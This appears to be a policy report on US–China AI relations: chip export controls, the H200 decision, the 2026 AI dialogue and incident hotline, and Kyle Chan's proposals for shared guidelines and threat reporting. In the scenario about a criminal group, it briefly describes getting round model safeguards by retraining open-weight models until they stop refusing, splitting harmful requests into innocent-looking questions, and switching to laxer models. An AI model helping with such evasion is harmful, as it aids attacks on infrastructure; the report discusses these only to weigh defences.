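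Much of the rapid growth in these figures might have happened anyway. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead the industry by 2030. Chinese companies would also have gained market share once Washington kept Nvidia's best chips out, even if their own chips had not improved. Edelman wondered whether Xi could have won support for such an expensive program without American pressure, and conceded that "we may never know".

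Like supporters of the controls, Chan does not expect Huawei's individual chips ever to match Nvidia's. He thinks China can make up part of the difference by linking many weaker chips together, though this uses more electricity, and that the results may be good enough to serve customers even if training the largest models remains difficult. He and the supporters disagree mainly about how much "good enough" chips would help China.

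Despite the controls, Chinese labs have stayed only several months behind the American leaders. Chan says the likely reasons include smuggled chips, the use of computers abroad, efficiency and distillation. A supporter of tighter controls could reply that smuggling and foreign data centers are gaps to close. Chan would keep the existing limits on advanced chips and machines but put most of the effort into faster permits for power plants and grid connections, incentives for American open-weight models and more compute for university researchers.

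### The H200 decision

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration pledged to drop its restrictions on the H20, one of Nvidia's less advanced AI chips. Chinese authorities then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, according to Fortune's *Greer says U.S.-China talks ‘about halfway there’ on rare earths* (2025). That autumn, ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reported that China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

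The Thornton China Center hosted a conversation with Michael Froman at Brookings on September 12, according to Brookings' announcement, *US-China trade wars* (2025). This is a fourth event that was certainly the center's. The announced topics were the trade war, its effects on supply chains and markets, and the chances of a deal. The announcement did not mention chips or AI, and it is unconfirmed whether Froman discussed them.

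In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. He still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations media briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, probably meaning the best that Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia. The speaker also said China had no plans to make a chip as good within two years.

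The arguments for and against controls lead to different predictions about what such sales would do.

| Effect of selling the H200 | Prediction from the case for controls | Prediction from the case against controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese training capacity | Rises quickly, and the American lead shrinks | Also rises, but Chinese labs keep depending on American hardware |
| Chinese chip makers | Gain state support with or without the sales | Lose customers to Nvidia and have less chance to improve their products with them |
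| US revenue | Nvidia earns more, but American AI companies face stronger competitors | Nvidia earns money that would otherwise go to Huawei and other Chinese firms |

These predictions were still untested when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Washington had cleared exports to ten Chinese companies, but no chips had shipped because Beijing had told its firms not to buy, according to the commentary podcast AI, Honestly. Beijing worried about depending on American chips and objected to a requirement to send them through US territory before delivery. So the decision had not yet added to Chinese training capacity or American revenue, and Chinese chip makers had kept their customers.

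Beijing's refusal weakens the argument that selling chips would persuade China to stop building its own, but it doesn't prove that the controls were harmless. Chan and Edelman could answer that years of restrictions had already convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and that an offer in 2025 came too late to change its mind. Beijing may also have been bargaining for better terms.

It is unconfirmed whether any H200s reached China after May. The controls were still under discussion on December 3, 2026, when US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke at Harvard. *Jamieson Greer at the IOP Forum* (Furman, 2026) lists them among the topics.

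### Can the United States slow down without losing its lead?

Chan discussed the race again in September 2026 on another Brookings podcast, The Current. In the episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, he and Elham Tabassi, another Brookings expert, talked with Thomas Wright about the danger of runaway AI, government regulation and the rivalry with China.

In April, Chan estimated that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind, which suggests that China could take the lead if American labs paused for longer than that while Chinese labs kept going. The gap may have narrowed since then. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a summer 2026 issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!, rated the Chinese model Kimi K3 roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until the month before. The best American models still led on broader measures.

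An American pause would probably slow Chinese labs too, because those that distill American models would have no better ones to learn from. Nobody knows by how much, and original Chinese research would continue. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published the same month by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that any American pause would require serious efforts to secure matching restraint from China.

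## What speakers argue about AI talks between the two governments

Any matching restraint from China would have to come from talks between the two governments, and those talks have a short and uneven history.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024, four months after Hass and Graham Webster had published a roadmap for such a dialogue. The meeting achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. On Brookings' July 2026 podcast from Geneva, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had left the two sides expecting different agendas and outcomes.

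Direct contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years, apart from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November. It resumed after President Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, when he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose team had prepared the visit, ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

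China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that officials held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). With AI on the trade agenda, a quarrel over tariffs could halt the AI talks, and either side can ask for a trade concession in return for a safety one. In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel draws on his years as a US diplomat to warn that unrelated issues have derailed such efforts before.

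Xi was in Washington that same week for his first state visit there in more than a decade (Hass, Czin and Chan, 2026, *What's next for US-China relations after Xi Jinping’s state visit?*). He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026).

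On September 26, both governments confirmed the dialogue and announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. The different names don't matter as long as both sides mean the same technology. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

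In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

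The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But in the same interview, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of a "major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first version would cover a ship's automatic defense against missiles, but the second probably would not. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

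By late November, the governments had a dialogue and had agreed in principle on a channel. They had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether the session planned for November took place is also unconfirmed.

### The events of October and November 2026

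Brookings scheduled three public discussions around these developments, but very little is known about what the speakers argued.

On October 2, a week after Xi's visit, the Thornton China Center held a conversation with Kevin Rudd about what comes next for US–China relations. It is unconfirmed whether he discussed AI.

The October 6 discussion was about how the two countries are moving toward regulating AI models for safety, according to Brookings. The speakers were very likely Kyle Chan, Matt Sheehan and James Andrew Lewis. China Daily's headline was about "practical ways for AI dialogue", so they probably discussed diplomacy as well as domestic rules. It is unconfirmed which speaker favored which approach.

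The discussion on November 23, four days after the Shenzhen summit, was about how the governments were moving forward with the dialogue and the emergency channel. Brookings announced it without naming speakers, and no account of it has emerged. It was the most timely of the three discussions because the channel's staffing and rules were still undecided.

Two other sources document the center's views on the talks much better: Hass's written interview of Chan shortly before the May summit, and the podcast he and Edelman recorded in Geneva on July 1.

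### What Hass, Chan and Edelman expect from talks

Hass, Chan and Edelman all base their case on self-interest. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Hass and Chan discuss terrorists and criminals who could use AI to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Chan argues that both countries are potential targets, so they can work together on this without trusting each other or giving up any national interest. Edelman makes the same point about the unofficial talks with Tsinghua and compares them to American and Soviet talks during the Cold War.

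This argument is persuasive for biological weapons, since an epidemic could spread to any country. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a government may tolerate or even employ hackers who only attack its rivals.

Hass mainly wanted diplomats to agree on the agenda and on realistic expectations before the talks began, to avoid repeating the 2024 failure. He thought the most pressing subject was AI's ability to strengthen cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Because the presidents announced the dialogue in May knowing they would meet again in September, he reasoned that they expected some progress by then. The September agreement on an incident channel supports his reasoning, though it was a modest step.

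Edelman added biological terrorism, which he said Chinese counterparts had raised as a concern. He doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive and called it "a pretty tall order". The AI passages in the September statements refer only to "risks and benefits", not to biological or cyber threats.

Hass asked Edelman, a former official, what people outside government could contribute. Edelman answered that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that governments can deny any connection with the results of unofficial talks.

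At the United Nations conference, Edelman heard calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He found the idea clear but doubted that an international body could keep up when national governments were already struggling to. He also pointed out that private companies, with help from universities, invented modern AI, and that "intergovernmental" usually means companies are not invited. His objection about companies also applies to the US–China dialogue, because officials can promise to report an incident, but the evidence will usually be on a company's servers.

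Chan expected Xi to use the talks to present China as a leader in global AI governance and perhaps to seek an official dialogue on military AI. Chan thought neither country would accept binding military limits. He also thought Xi might seek a "floor" under the competition, an assurance that American restrictions would not grow into a broader effort to contain China.

### Guidelines, threat reports and a hotline

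In the interview, Chan proposed three measures. To see what each is for, suppose a criminal group wants software that can shut down a city's water pumps.

Chan wants the two governments to agree on nonbinding safety guidelines that identify high-risk uses of AI and set basic restrictions on cyber, chemical and biological help. The guidelines would address what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a group that is refused help by an American model tries a Chinese model with looser rules. If developers in both countries followed the same guidelines, the group would gain nothing by switching.

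Open-weight models are the biggest problem for this plan. The group can download one and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall copies already in circulation. The guidelines could include a recommendation that developers test a model before publishing it, but a company that delayed a release for safety might lose customers to one that did not.

Politics in Washington may also hinder the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Voluntary guidelines are more likely than binding ones to survive that objection, which is a good reason for Chan to start with them.

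**Limited sharing of threat information.** The group now splits its request into dozens of small, innocent-looking questions. A Chinese company notices the pattern and closes the account. Under Chan's proposal, the Chinese government would send Washington a short report with sample prompts, the pattern and the suspected aim. American companies could then search their own records for the same pattern and catch the group when it moved to their models.

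The most useful reports are also the riskiest to send. Attackers could learn to avoid detection from a report on how a company caught one of them, and the receiving country's own hackers could use a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Each government would therefore be tempted to send only its less sensitive reports, and neither would report a group that worked for its own intelligence services.

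Mistrust between the companies makes this harder. American developers that accuse Chinese labs of distillation probably won't want to show those labs how their defenses work. Bessent also said in November that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne. Someone who takes that view will see Chinese developers mainly as a source of the threat.

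Chan thinks an emergency hotline would help the two governments establish who was responsible for an attack and avoid a mistaken retaliation. For example, American investigators might find that attackers used a Chinese AI model to shut down pumps, and some officials might suspect Beijing. A Chinese official could then explain on the hotline that the account belonged to a known criminal group and send the records. In some cases, the two governments might even respond together.

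As with the patrol boat in the scenario games, a hotline call is useful only if it comes with evidence that the other side can check. Officials might also not call at all, because reporting an accident means admitting that a domestic company made a serious mistake. They may prefer to wait until the facts are clearer. Clear thresholds, agreed in advance, would make waiting harder to justify.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls and low-level reports could build that habit. It is unclear which incidents the AI channel would cover. In September, the governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News. An accident with an AI-guided weapon could fall under either arrangement, so officials should decide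 in advance which one applies.

The hotline is the only one of Chan's measures that the governments have clearly taken up. Bessent's plan to share testing methods is a step toward the guidelines, since developers who test for the same dangers may later find it easier to agree on rules.

### Sharing information, managing crises or limiting AI

Experts disagree about how much the two governments should attempt in their official dialogue. Mark MacCarthy, of Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation, and his coauthor Carl Schonander argue for modest expectations and against two proposals that are more ambitious.

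Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for safety agreements that would restrict China's AI development somewhat and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the dialogue like an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control. He wants a crisis-management system in which the two governments define red lines on issues such as cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too much for the next phase.

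| Aim of the talks | Main supporters | What the governments would have to do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | MacCarthy and Schonander; Chan | Disclose some risks, testing methods and cases of misuse | Both governments accept this as the purpose of the dialogue |
| Managing crises | Triolo; Chan, through the hotline | Define red lines and answer alerts | Channel agreed; no published red lines or procedures |
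| Limiting AI development | McGuire | Restrict their own developers and let the other side check | No known limits; "minimum guardrails" undefined |

The best reason for limits is that the other two aims mostly help after someone has built a dangerous model. If a model got out of control, a phone call might come too late. Limits would apply earlier, but each government would need proof that the other was keeping to them. Inspectors would have to look at computing centers and perhaps at the models, which both countries guard closely. Trump's hostility to regulation makes such an agreement even less likely during his presidency.

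Managing crises looks more achievable than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, because the governments have now agreed on a channel. But their caution still applies to the harder half of Triolo's plan, because a red line on cyber operations would restrict each country's intelligence services, and neither government has shown any interest in that. Sharing information is the easiest aim to reach, but officials could do it for years without making anyone safer. A fair test of the dialogue would be whether a developer in either country changes how it tests or releases a model because of something it learned there.

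### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

In Geneva, Chinese officials wanted relief from export controls, and some may ask for it again. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would loosen its controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for stronger safety commitments from China. The Carnegie Endowment says Washington should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. Chan did not propose such a deal in his interview with Hass.

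The argument against the trade is that its two halves are unequal. A chip in a Chinese data center keeps working for years, even if Beijing drops its promise after a month. The promise is hard to check, and the extra compute could help train the models the deal is supposed to make safer. Chan's point about shared interests is another argument against the trade. If China itself needs protection from AI-assisted terrorism, it has reason to cooperate without a reward, and a reward would encourage it to hold back next time.

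The case for a trade begins with China's suspicion that safety is a pretext. Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, according to Kimmel. Beijing cannot easily tell a sincere safety proposal from another attempt to slow Chinese AI, so if Washington gave up something valuable, that would be strong evidence of sincerity. If the controls become less effective as Chinese chips improve, Washington would also do better to trade them early. It could reduce the risk by offering rented computing time in foreign data centers instead of chips, because it could end the rental if China broke the agreement.

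On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi still reached understandings on guardrails and military AI, so Beijing does not make every statement about AI safety conditional on access to chips.

Washington also has little left to offer under its current export limits. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under license and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne. To interest Beijing, the United States would probably have to offer its newest chips or chipmaking machines, which would make a broken promise much more damaging.

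For now, the case against a trade is stronger. But China has given up almost nothing in the commitments it has made so far. A limit on training large models, verified by foreign inspectors, would be a major concession, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept one while the United States kept all its controls in place.
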